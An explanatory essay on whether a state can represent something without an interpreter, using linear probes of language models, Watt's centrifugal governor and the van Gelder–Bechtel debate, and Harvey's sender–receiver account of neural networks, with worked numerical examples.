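# Whether Representation Depends on an Interpreter: From the Centrifugal Governor to Probes of Neural Networks

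## What it means to say that one thing represents another

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. A memory of a street is a representation, and many researchers think certain patterns of firing in a rat's brain and certain numbers inside a language model are too. Researchers use such states to explain how a system copes with things that are distant, hidden or absent. They disagree about what makes a state a representation, and one long-running dispute is over whether a state can stand for something by itself or only if someone, or another part of the system, interprets it that way.

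Experiments like Gurnee and Tegmark's raise this question for neural networks. They gave the language model Llama-2 the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the numbers it computed internally. They then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. The probe also worked on names left out of the fitting, which they took as evidence that the model had learned more than "superficial statistics". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, finds the same inference across a large literature, where researchers conclude that a network represents a property if a probe can predict that property from the network's internal activity.

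### How a linear probe works

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. For each input, every unit computes a number called its activation. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations at each layer for each word or piece of a word, but three are enough to show how a probe works.

Imagine a network that takes in the name of a city and has a layer of three units. An experimenter wants to know whether the layer carries information about which hemisphere the city is in. She runs the names of four cities through the network and writes down the value each unit outputs.

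| City | Hemisphere | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | north | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ottawa | north | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lima | south | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Perth | south | 2 | 0 | 4 |

No single unit separates the northern cities from the southern ones. Unit 1 is at 2 for both Oslo and Perth, and unit 3 is at 2 for both Ottawa and Lima. She averages the northern cities, which gives (3, 1, 1), averages the southern ones, which gives (1, 1, 3), and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, (2, 0, −2), is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of activations that she can read as one number. Here that number is twice unit 1 minus twice unit 3. Oslo and Ottawa both score 4, while Lima and Perth both score −4. Zero is halfway between the scores of the two averages, so she reads any positive score as "north". If Hanoi produces the activations (3, 5, 2), its score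 is 2, and the probe correctly classifies it as northern.

This recipe goes by the name of mass-mean probing, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it to 25 language models to look for a direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general form of a linear probe:

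$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ the weights, $b$ an offset, and $g$ a rule that turns the raw score into a prediction. In the example, $W$ is (2, 0, −2), $b$ is zero, and $g$ is "north if positive". For a quantity such as latitude, $g$ leaves the score unchanged. Most probes get their weights from training that reduces errors on labelled examples, rather than from subtracting averages, but the finished probe has the same form.

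Everything here except the activations came from the experimenter. She chose hemisphere as the property, labelled the cities and decided that the formula would be a weighted sum. She has learned that hemisphere is decodable from the layer, meaning that a probe of this kind can predict it to some stated accuracy. This doesn't show that the network uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To find out whether that is so, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

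Success with a probe also does not show that a network has learned more than word associations. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which assign each word 300 numbers recording which other words tend to occur near it. For a place name, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words. These averages accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates, against 87 percent for Llama-2-7B. Vectors tied to individual Wikipedia articles, which are separate for towns of the same name, reached 79 percent. Llama-2 was still clearly more accurate, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the article vectors on the same places. The averaged word vectors also separated sentences about pain from matched controls, scoring 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 25 language models in which Tagliabue and colleagues had reported a "pain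 axis" scored 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz concludes that decodability by itself cannot distinguish a model of the world from word associations, but does not claim that language models lack such a model.

Does a table of word associations represent the map of the world, then? That depends on what "represents" requires.

### Vehicle, content, user and observer

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state is about. A pattern of activations could be the vehicle, and a city's lying in the northern hemisphere could be the content. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from Olah and colleagues, who write in one place that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network. In another,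 they write that a network looks for the eyes and whiskers of a cat, which treats features as parts of the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this confusion hides two separate research questions: which contents a model represents, and which of its parts carry them. Using "feature" only for the property of the input is clearer.

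Either a user or an observer can do the interpreting. A user is a system, or part of one, that responds to a vehicle because of what the vehicle stands for. It is sometimes called a "consumer" or "interpreter". An observer is a person or instrument that describes the system from outside. A probe is an observer's instrument.

Most philosophers think that correlation alone is not enough for representation. The height of the mercury in a thermometer correlates with the temperature of the air. But correlation is symmetric, and nobody thinks that the air temperature represents the mercury. The height also correlates with the temperature of the glass and, in summer, with the number of people at the beach. The person who hung the thermometer outside the window picks out the air temperature as what the height represents, since the correlations alone do not.

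Tree rings are a clearer example, because nobody built them to be read. The number of rings correlates with the tree's age, but as the entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, nothing in the tree reads them. Droughts and fires can leave a tree with fewer rings than its age in years. If a forester then gets the age wrong, the mistake is in the forester's inference, not in the tree. The same applies when climate scientists reconstruct past temperatures from the density of the wood in far northern forests. In many of those forests, density stopped tracking measured temperatures in the second half of the twentieth century, so the reconstructions failed there without any mistake by the trees.

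A vehicle misrepresents when it is wrong about its content, not merely when it has an unusual cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the distinction between correct and incorrect representation as arguably central to the subject. The height of a mercury column in direct sunlight has an unusual cause, but it is wrong only if something determines that it was supposed to give the air temperature.

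### Information, usability and use

Disputes over representation often go wrong because the two sides require different things of a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four conditions that a state inside a system may meet. Take a rat looking for food in a maze. First, a state in its brain may carry information about the maze, meaning that it varies statistically with something there. Second, the information may be useful, meaning relevant to the rat's goals. Information about the layout is useful, but information about the texture of the walls is not, unless the rat wants to climb out. Third, the information may be in a format that later stages of processing could use. Fourth, those later stages may actually use it.

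In practice, a state can meet some of these conditions and not others. The signals leaving the retina carry very useful information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder could extract it only after several more stages of processing. Information about wall texture might be easy to decode but useless. A state could even be useful and easy to decode while nothing downstream responds to it.

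Baker and colleagues then sort how researchers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate represents their excitement. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. Much of machine learning uses the word this way, which lets researchers compare internal states mathematically without first arguing about whether they "really" represent. But at Level 1, a representation cannot be wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, yet their visual system holds as much information about the cup's position as before. Level 1 also has trouble explaining why a brain or a network has later layers, since processing can preserve or destroy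 information about the input but cannot add any.

At Level 2, a representation must be something the system could use, so its information must be useful, in a usable format, or both. The standard method is linear probing, which assumes that the chosen property matters to the system and that a weighted sum reasonably approximates what the next stage could do. Level 2 gives later layers a purpose, which is to turn information that was present but inaccessible into a form that a simple decoder can read. It also makes error possible. Suppose the brain region that responds to faces responds identically to an electrical socket. At Level 1 it correctly signals "face or socket", but if its task is to recognise other people, it has made a mistake. The scientist chose that task, however, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about which task is right.

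Level 3 requires that a state actually be used. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many states in its brain carry information about direction, but only those that affect its judgement count at this level. Neuroscientists give particular weight to the visual area MT because interventions there change the monkey's decisions. A state is in error at this level when its effects would have suited a different situation, as when a hand closes on empty air. Even clear evidence that a state drives behaviour does not settle what it represents. Level 3 also leaves out states that matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound and does not yet understand.

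Baker and colleagues say repeatedly that each level suits its own kind of research, and the levels are not a ranking. Still, in an informal poll they held at a 2024 conference, some participants said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and none said the reverse. A paper that uses a probe as evidence for a conclusion about how the model interprets the world may have moved from a lower level to a higher one in the same way.

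Baker and colleagues remark that the retina does represent which object is in view, given a complicated enough decoder, and that the rest of the person's brain contains such a decoder. So one could say that the retina represents objects for its owner but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power, much as an encrypted file represents its contents only to someone with the key. In their view, whether a format is usable in such cases always depends on assumptions about what the decoder or user can do. Computer scientists had already built this dependence into measures of "usable" information.

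### Three ways of being relative to an interpreter

The phrase "decoder or user" conflates two very different interpreters. Someone who says that representation is relative to an interpreter might mean either one, or something else.

People who say that representation depends on an interpreter might mean that it is observer-relative, so that a state represents something only given an outside observer's choice of labels and decoder. Without the experimenter, the three activations for Oslo are just numbers that lead to other numbers. Tree rings fit this description well. *Readout Representation* (2025) comes close to it by proposing to define a neural representation by what a decoder can recover from it. Even there, the observer chooses only the decoder and what to look for. Whether a given decoder would succeed is a fact about the neural activity, even if nobody ever tries it.

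The claim that all representation depends on an interpreter leads to a regress. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) starts with the word "cat", which is about cats because it makes people think about cats. If those thoughts also got their content from an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on. Shea concludes that at least some mental representations must have content that does not come from an interpreter. But this argument does not rule out the narrower claim that people's thoughts have content of their own, while a language model's activations have content only for the people who probe them.

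The interpreter might instead be a user inside the system. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' calls. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's terms, one monkey is the producer of a call and another is the consumer, which responds to it. What the call means depends on the consumer's behaviour. Roughly, the call is true in the circumstance in which that response would help the monkey to survive. This content is relative to a user, but it existed before anyone studied monkeys, and a zoologist can be wrong about it. For Baker and colleagues, the user is whatever process the representation feeds into that performs the task in question, which may be the whole animal, one brain area or one layer of a network. Philosophers disagree about how simple a user can be, including whether a valve moved by the arms of a steam-engine governor thereby uses the arms as a sign of the engine's speed.

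What counts as inside a system may depend on where an observer draws its boundary. A thermometer on a kitchen wall contains no user, but the household does if it includes the person who reads the thermometer and turns up the heating. Baker and colleagues give the example of a crying infant. Within the infant, the state behind the crying may represent only discomfort, but within the system of infant and parent, the same state represents a need for someone to come.

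This problem is acute in neural networks, because nobody labels their parts. To claim that one part of a network uses what another part represents, we must first divide the network into parts. Williams and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. A single direction may split into several finer ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to say which result is correct. Many researchers treat this as a defect of the method, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true division to find. Biologists choose whether to describe cells, organs or whole organisms according to what they want to explain, without asking which is the real mechanism.

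If that is right, it is unclear how much of the user-relative view survives. Perhaps representation still depends on an observer, since whoever draws the boundaries also decides who the users are. The comparison with biology suggests a milder reading. A physiologist chooses to talk about the heart rather than its cells, but that choice does not determine what the heart does.

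## The steam-engine governor

The question of whether a valve can be a user concerns the centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the late eighteenth century. Millwrights already used the device in windmills. Watt used it to control an engine's speed, because an engine that drives a row of looms speeds up when some of the looms stop and slows down when they start again. In the governor, a vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end, and the faster the spindle turns, the farther the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the valve on the steam pipe. When the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam gets through and the engine slows down. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

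Many cognitive scientists thought of the mind as a kind of computer, which works by storing and transforming representations. Tim van Gelder (1995) used the governor to challenge this view in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* He proposed that the mind might instead be a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time according to differential equations and often influence one another. He thought the governor showed that a machine could solve a real control problem without representing anything, and he suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like computers.

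### Two ways to control an engine

For contrast, van Gelder imagined a computational governor for the same engine. If the engine should run at 5 radians per second (about 48 turns a minute) but is running at 6, this governor measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with the target and finds a difference of 1. It then measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure has to fall and how far to close the valve, and closes it by that amount. Then it measures the speed again and repeats the process. Whenever the speed matches the target, it skips the calculations.

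A computational governor contains a number that stands for the engine's speed. Van Gelder held that representation usually occurs together with computation, with steps carried out in a repeating order, and with what he called homuncularity, the division of a system into parts that each do a subtask and pass on the result. Watt's governor does not work in steps. No measurement comes before the arms move, and engine speed, arm angle and valve opening all change together.

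This equation describes how the arms move:

$$\theta'' = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\theta'$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, $\theta'$ is how fast that angle is changing, and $\theta''$ is how fast $\theta'$ is changing. The engine's speed is $\omega$, and $n$ is a gearing constant, the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the engine. Gravity is $g$, the length of an arm is $l$, and $r$ measures the friction in the hinges. The terms on the right-hand side describe how the rotation swings the arms out, gravity pulls them back down, and friction slows their movement.

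Take a governor with arms half a metre long ($l$ = 0.5 m), a spindle that turns once for each turn of the engine ($n$ = 1), and $g$ = 9.8 m/s². When the arms have settled at a steady angle, $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ are both zero, so the outward swing and gravity must balance. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, that gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l n^2 \omega^2} = \frac{19.6}{\omega^2}$$

| Engine speed (rad/s) | Angle at which the arms settle |
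|---|---|
| 2 | 0° |
| 4 | 0° |
| 4.5 | 15° |
| 5 | 38° |
| 5.5 | 50° |
| 6 | 57° |
| 7 | 66° |

Below about 4.4 rad/s, the rotation is too slow to lift the balls, and the arms hang straight down whatever the speed. The formula gives no angle in this range because it would require a cosine greater than 1. Above this range, each speed has its own angle.

Now suppose the engine has been running steadily at 5 rad/s when several looms stop and its speed jumps to 6 rad/s. (A real flywheel would take a little time to speed up, but an instant jump keeps the arithmetic simple.) The balls are heavy, so at the moment of the change the arms are still at 38° and not moving. The equation gives them an acceleration of about 5.4 rad/s², and a tenth of a second later they have only reached about 40°. Using the table to read the engine's speed off the arms would then give about 5.05 rad/s, when the true speed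 is 6 rad/s.

If something then held the engine at 6 and the hinges had little friction, the arms would swing past 57° before settling there. With no friction, they would reach 72°, the resting angle for an engine running at 8. So the reading would start too low, pass through the correct value and then be too high.

In a real engine the speed does not stay at 6, because the arms close the valve as they rise. A full description needs a second equation for how $\omega$ changes as the valve opens and closes. Each equation then contains a quantity that the other governs. Van Gelder called this coupling, and his case against representation depends on it.

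### The valve as user

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, accepted this account of how the governor works but rejected van Gelder's conclusion. Van Gelder, following John Haugeland, took the core of representation to be a state that "stands in for some further state of affairs" and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel quoted this definition with approval, and thought that the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the flywheel.

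His analysis of representation has three parts: the thing represented, the representation, and a user. The representation carries information that the user relies on to act or think about the thing represented. In the governor, the thing represented is the flywheel's speed, the representation is the arm angle, and the user is the valve. Inman Harvey's formula for representation divides a system into senders and receivers, so he would also ask what the sender is.

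Allen Newell, a founder of the computational side of cognitive science, had proposed a similar test in his definition of designation, which he made relative to a process. Roughly, X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as its input and its behaviour thereby depends on Y. Watt's governor passes this test without any symbols or calculations, because the valve takes the arm angle as its input and how far it opens thereby depends on the engine's speed.

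The division into parts is also less arbitrary here than in a neural network. Bechtel points out that each part of the engine works on a different physical principle. Steam pressure and the resistance of the load set the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force sets the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage sets the valve. An engineer could still divide the machine differently, but this division follows real physical differences between the parts.

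### Van Gelder's four arguments

Van Gelder gave four arguments against the view that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. He recognised that many people start with this view, but called the intuition misleading.

Van Gelder's first argument is that if the angle of the arms were a representation, it ought to be useful to describe it as one, yet standard explanations of the governor "never talk about representations". Bechtel replies that an explanation need not use the word, as long as it identifies a state that stands in for another and that some part of the system uses because it does. He thinks van Gelder's own explanation meets this test, since it describes arms that rise with the speed of the wheel and thereby close the valve.

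Bechtel is right about the word, but the explanation he cites is purely causal. The wheel moves the arms, and the arms move the valve. The same description fits three dominoes, and nobody thinks the middle one represents the first. His better point is that Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the flywheel's speed, which cannot pull a lever, into a position, which can. Baker and colleagues also draw this distinction between information that is merely present and information in a usable format. The middle domino does nothing comparable, because the first could just as well have knocked over the third.

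Van Gelder next granted, for the sake of argument, that the arm angle correlates with the speed, and objected that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and says that representation also requires a user. On his account, Watt designed the governor so that the valve could use the arm angle as an indicator of the flywheel's speed. This answers the objection as van Gelder put it, but the answer depends mostly on what counts as "use", and the valve uses the angle only in a very weak sense. It has no goal of its own and no other measure of speed to compare with the angle. If someone disconnected the spindle from the engine and turned it by hand, the valve would open and close exactly as before.

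That doesn't refute Bechtel, because users can respond to a representational vehicle that has the wrong cause. A driver whose speedometer has jammed at a high reading may slow down unnecessarily. But the driver, unlike the valve, has some idea of what the needle is for. Anyone who thinks use requires such understanding will not accept the valve as a user, and Bechtel's reply gives them no reason to change their minds.

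Van Gelder then withdraws his concession that the angle of the arms correlates with the engine's speed. He calls talk of a correlation "grossly inadequate" because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing, and they keep moving the valve while they lag. In the worked example, the arms were at the angle for 5 when the engine was already running at 6.

Bechtel sees no difficulty in this, because an effect that represents its cause may take several steps to produce, and so may arrive late and be partly wrong. He also appeals to Ruth Millikan's view that a state can represent something even if the two never correlate. Suppose engineers build an instrument to detect radiation leaks, and no leak ever happens. Any alarm it gives is false, but the alarm is still about a radiation leak, because the instrument's purpose is to detect leaks.

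The lag argument fails because it would also rule out clear cases of representation. A thermometer under the tongue reads low for the first minute, but it still shows body temperature. It is harder to say whether the lagging arms are wrong. Calling 38° a mistake at 6 rad/s requires a standard for what the angle should have been. The table supplies one, but only for arms that have settled, and no part of the governor uses it. One could equally say that the angle represents the speed a moment earlier, in which case a slight lag is not an error.

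A broken drive gives a clearer case. If the gear that turns the spindle comes loose while the engine is running, the arms drop and the valve opens wide, as it should when an engine is going too slowly. This engine then goes too fast, and the open valve keeps speeding it up. If the arms represent anything, they are now misrepresenting the engine's speed as too low.

The table also shows a failure of correlation that isn't caused by lag. The arms hang in the same position at a steady 2 rad/s and a steady 4, so an observer could not tell these speeds apart by looking at the arms. If the engine is supposed to run at 5 rad/s, the valve should be set the same way in both cases, because the engine is too slow and should get as much steam as possible. If the valve is the user, then hanging arms need only mean "too slow". An observer measuring the angle with a protractor might want more detail, and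 could get it at other angles.

Van Gelder considered his last argument the deepest. The engine's speed determines the angle of the arms, while the angle determines the speed through the valve, and both happen continuously. He concluded that representation is "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply" to such a relationship. Bechtel answers that a thing can stand in for something it is coupled to and also help change it. He compares the governor with fermentation in living cells, a system whose parts are just as tightly coupled. When a cell uses energy, it produces a molecule called ADP. Biochemists treat the amount of available ADP as carrying the information that the cell needs more energy. ADP also keeps fermentation going, which supplies that energy.

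Everyday instruments support Bechtel. A driver watches the speedometer and adjusts the accelerator, which changes the speed, which moves the needle. The needle still shows the speed. Mutual influence alone, then, does not rule out representation. (Whether coupling of this kind even arises in neural networks is a separate matter, which comes up with an evolved agent that has a simulated body.)

But coupling does create a difficulty for the three-part analysis that the speedometer example does not show. Each part of a loop acts on the next, so the analysis fits other sets of parts just as well. The speed of the flywheel carries information about how far the valve is open, and the arms respond to that speed and so change the valve. One could therefore make the absurd-sounding claim that the speed represents the valve opening and the arms are the user.

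The reversed description is wrong only because Watt built the governor to keep the engine steady, not the valve, which has to move to keep the engine steady. Bechtel can give this reason because, in his theory, a representation must have the function of carrying its information, and functions come from a history of selection. That selection is social in engineering and would have to be biological in a frog. The valve therefore counts as the user of the arm angle partly because of how it moves now and partly because of what Watt wanted the governor to do in the eighteenth century.

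Bechtel's account gives a mixed answer to the question of who the interpreter is. If everyone left the mill, the valve would still close as the arms rose. No one would be there to use the table of angles, but the table was never part of the machine. The reason the mechanism exists does not depend on who is looking at it, so a visitor who took the governor for a decoration would be mistaken. On this account, the representation is user-relative rather than observer-relative, but it also depends on a designer, who was neither a part of the engine nor a mere spectator.

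### Van Gelder's later concessions

Van Gelder did not rule out representations in all dynamical systems, which makes the case against Bechtel weaker than it would otherwise be. *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* (Eliasmith, 1997) points out that the same 1995 paper concedes that an approach to the mind with no place for representation "may seem doomed". The 1995 paper then suggests that trajectories or attractors could serve as representations. A trajectory is the path a system's state follows over time, and an attractor is a state or pattern of change towards which the system tends to move. For example, if the governor spins at 6 rad/s and its hinges have friction, an arm angle of 57° is an attractor.

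Eliasmith agreed with van Gelder that the governor represents nothing. But he objected that a notion of representation broad enough to include attractors leaves no clear reason to exclude the governor. Such a notion also separates properties that van Gelder had initially grouped together, since the new representations would occur in systems that do not compute in van Gelder's sense.

Bechtel suspects that the real dispute is about the format of representations. He quotes van Gelder and Robert Port, who write that dynamical systems can have representations and differ from computers in that their rules apply to numerical states. On this reading, dynamicists object to the idea of sentence-like symbols that sit in memory until a rule operates on them. The governor's arms are nothing like such symbols, and Bechtel never says they are. He calls the arm angle a very low-level representation and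 the governor "not a particularly interesting case".

### What representation adds to the equation

Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, separated two claims that van Gelder had treated as one: that systems like the governor contain no representations, and that scientists do not need the idea of representation to explain them. Chemero thought the first was probably false, since the arm angle fits a reasonable definition of a representation. But the second might still be true, even if Bechtel won the exchange. An engineer can calculate the position of the arms at any moment from the equation and the engine's speed. Adding that the angle represents the speed does not improve the calculation, so it is unclear what it adds to the explanation.

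Bechtel's point about design suggests an answer. The equation describes how the arms move but does not explain why Watt put them there. Suppose he had instead used a small pump, driven by the engine, whose pressure rose with the engine's speed and pushed the valve closed. The equation would not apply, because there would be no arms and no $\theta$. Yet the two governors would work for the same reason. In each, one part varies with the engine's speed in a form that can move a valve. That description covers both machines, and an engineer could use it to see what any replacement for the arms would have to do.

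That is a gain, although it may not require the word "represents". An engineer would call the arms or the pump a sensor and the whole arrangement negative feedback, and that description would be complete. Someone who shares Bechtel's view can reply that a sensor in a feedback loop is a low-level representation. Chemero could accept that and still ask why anyone should prefer the philosophical term.

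Nielsen took up the challenge in 2010. A loose remark that the angle represents the speed was never likely to add anything to an exact equation, so Nielsen looked for a representational account that was just as detailed. The way to get one is to solve the equation of motion for the engine's speed:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\theta'' + r\theta' + \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta}{\cos\theta \sin\theta}}$$

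On this account, the vehicle is the arms' angle together with the speed at which it is changing and its acceleration, which removes the lag that van Gelder pointed to. In the example, just after the engine jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are motionless at 38° but accelerating upwards at 5.35 radians per second per second. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 6. At the top of the frictionless swing, the arms are at 72°, and the angle alone would correspond to 8. But they are accelerating back down at about 8.2 radians per second per second, and the formula again gives 6.

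The formula gives no answer when the arms hang straight down and motionless, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. In that case, an engine turning at a speed of 2 still looks the same as one turning at 4.

The formula works everywhere else because it is the equation of motion rearranged, and so must give the correct speed whenever that equation is correct. The same method works for other instruments that lag. If the air suddenly warms up, the mercury in a thermometer takes a while to catch up, but someone who knows how quickly the mercury is rising and how the thermometer responds to heat can calculate the true temperature straight away. The temperature is therefore decodable from the mercury, but this does not show that anything uses the mercury in that way.

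It is unclear whether the valve uses all three of Nielsen's quantities. The arms may be at 40° because they have settled there, with the engine at a steady 5.06, or because they are passing 40° on their way up after the engine has just jumped to 6. Nielsen's formula distinguishes these cases, but the linkage puts the valve in exactly the same position in both. In the second case the valve is also moving and will be more nearly closed a moment later, so over time it does respond to the difference. It does so because the linkage passes on each new angle as the arms rise. The angle alone sets the valve, even though it is a poorer guide to the speed than Nielsen's combination.

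Nielsen concluded that the dynamical and representational accounts are compatible, because the equation describes how the representation works. This removes one reason for choosing between them, but it does not provide the extra prediction that Chemero had found missing, which no rearrangement of the same equation could provide.

### Whether any test could settle the case

By then the governor had become an example of a different problem, how to tell whether a system contains representations. Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, argued that cognitive science has no workable test for this. They started from Cliff and Noble's 1997 question of how anyone would recognise internal representations if evolution had produced them. Without an answer, they wrote, the dispute over whether minds use representations is "a debate for the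 sake of appearance".

Haselager and colleagues examine a basic method that involves finding an isomorphism, a mapping between the states of a system and the states of something else that preserves the relations between them. In the governor, for instance, higher speeds go with higher arms. They conclude that this method is far too unconstrained, and they use the governor as their practical example.

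The method finds too much because several quantities in the engine match one another. Above 4.4 rad/s, the resting angle of the arms matches the speed of the engine, but it also matches the height of the balls, the opening of the valve and, as long as the boiler pressure stays the same, the load. The load matches because Watt's governor does not hold the speed perfectly constant. With a heavier load, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, where the arms hang lower and let in the extra steam it needs. The method therefore gives no reason to say that the arms represent the engine's speed rather than the number of looms it is driving.

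Adding a user does not settle whether the governor represents speed or load. The valve should open wider both when the engine is slow and when the load is heavy, so its response fits either description. Watt set out to regulate speed, which supports the first description, but a mill owner could reasonably say that the governor is there to supply enough steam for the looms.

Interventions also do little to settle whether the arms represent the engine's speed. If an engineer lifted the arms to 57° by hand while the engine was running at a speed of 5, the valve would partly close and the engine would slow down. This shows that the arms affect the valve, which van Gelder and Bechtel both took for granted. They agreed on the physics, so they would have predicted the same result for this and any other experiment on the governor. If they meant different things by "representation", the difference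 was hard to see, since both endorsed the same sentence about one thing standing in for another.

A test may still be possible, but "standing in" can mean several things, some easier to test than others. In one stricter sense, a stand-in must be able to guide the system when the thing it stands for is out of reach. Bechtel mentions Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's related argument that some tasks, such as planning for things that are not present, are "representation hungry". By this standard, the two governors would differ if their connection to the flywheel broke. The computational governor could be programmed to keep using the last speed it had stored, which would work well enough until the load changed. Watt's governor stores nothing, and its arms would fall as soon as the spindle stopped turning. Van Gelder was therefore right about Watt's governor in this stricter sense, but Bechtel had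 claimed only that the arms stand in for the speed while the engine is turning them.

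## A neural network divided into senders and receivers

Bechtel could identify the valve as the user of the arm angle because the valve is a separate piece of metal. In a neural network, thousands of units do much the same arithmetic, and the boundaries between parts are far less obvious. Harvey (1992), in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, concluded that a network has internal representations only relative to an observer's way of dividing it into communicating parts.

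Inman Harvey worked at the University of Sussex on robots whose control networks came from artificial evolution rather than a designer. Like van Gelder, he thought the computer was a bad metaphor for the brain and wanted researchers to treat brains as dynamical systems. But his paper was not a reply to van Gelder's argument about the governor. It came out as a technical report in November 1992, three years before van Gelder's paper, although the *AISB Quarterly* did not print it until 1996, according to Harvey's list of publications. Harvey had seen a 1992 report by van Gelder with nearly the same title as the 1995 paper, and cited it for a point about timing in networks.

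### Harvey's formula

Harvey began with public symbols such as words and signs. He wanted anyone who claims that a symbol represents something to fill in every place in the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". P is the vehicle, Q is the sender, R is the content and S is the user. Bechtel's three-part analysis leaves out the sender.

With a traffic light, P is the red lamp, Q is the authority that runs the lights, R is the instruction to stop and S is the driver. People rarely mention Q and S because everyone in a town shares the same convention. Harvey's counterexample was that in Mao's China a red light meant "go". Red Guards did demand this in the 1960s, though it probably never became general practice, and the example works even if the change was only proposed. The lamp would be the same under either convention, so nobody could discover what it represents by studying the lamp.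 Harvey therefore asked anyone who talks about representation to name Q and S, and at least to suggest how the convention between them arose.

Harvey then turned to computer programs. A programmer might use a variable called pop_size to represent the size of a population, to herself and to anyone else who reads the program. Another variable, i, might count the passes through a loop in one place and do a different job elsewhere. He thought programmers make sense of this by imagining a team of little people, or homunculi, some of whom keep the count while others look it up. Among these homunculi, i represents the count. The program's listing shows which instructions set the variable and which read it, so the senders and receivers are easy to identify.

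A neural network has no such listing. The experimenter decides what the input and output units stand for, much as the programmer does with pop_size, but nobody has decided this for the hidden units in between. Harvey compared researchers who search those units for meanings to people who read the future in a sacrificed chicken's innards. He thought it was more principled for an observer to first divide the network into modules, and then treat the activations that pass from one module (Q) to another (S) as messages.

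Because a network is only a collection of units, connections and weights, Harvey expected there would usually be many ways to divide it, "with little to choose between them". In his view, someone who claims that a network contains internal representations is therefore proposing one of these divisions.

### One state, two receivers

A small example shows how much depends on the receiver. Suppose a robot has a camera and two hidden units. Unit 1 measures the brightness of the left half of the picture, and unit 2 measures that of the right half. Two other units control the wheels. The speed unit adds the two hidden activations, and the turning unit subtracts unit 2's activation from unit 1's.

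| Hidden units | Speed unit (sum) | Turning unit (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 2 |

When the hidden units hold (3, 1), the speed unit receives 4 and the turning unit receives 2. The state represents the total amount of light for the speed unit, and how much brighter the left side is for the turning unit. The speed unit would respond the same way to (2, 2), and the turning unit to (4, 2). The question of what (3, 1) represents therefore has at least two correct answers unless it specifies a receiver.

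An experimenter could also fit a probe that doubles the value of unit 1 and subtracts the value of unit 2, which gives 5. No part of the robot computes this number. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) would still count the 5 as represented, because the paper uses "represented" for everything that someone could decode. On Harvey's account, the 5 represents something only to the experimenter. In a later paper, *Misrepresentations*, he blamed much of the controversy over representation on people using the word in incompatible senses without noticing.

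The robot's code is arbitrary, like the use of a red traffic light to mean stop, as long as the senders and receivers share it. Suppose an engineer reverses the sign of unit 2, so that the hidden units now hold (3, −1), and rewires the wheel units to match. The speed unit now subtracts, and 3 − (−1) is still 4. The turning unit now adds, and 3 + (−1) is still 2. The robot moves exactly as before, but an observer who applies the old rules to (3, −1) will get 2 for the total and 4 for the difference, the reverse of the correct values. In a trained network, senders and receivers come to share a code because training adjusts their weights together.

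### Moving the boundary

So far, the boundary has run between the hidden units and the two wheel units, and each wheel unit has been a separate receiver. An observer could instead group the wheel units into one module. This module receives both 4 and 2, which determine the original pair because half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1. For this module, the hidden state represents the brightness of each side separately.

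The observer could instead put the speed unit on the sender's side and make the motor the receiver. The message to the motor is then 4. The pair (3, 1) becomes part of the sender's internal working and no longer represents anything to the motor.

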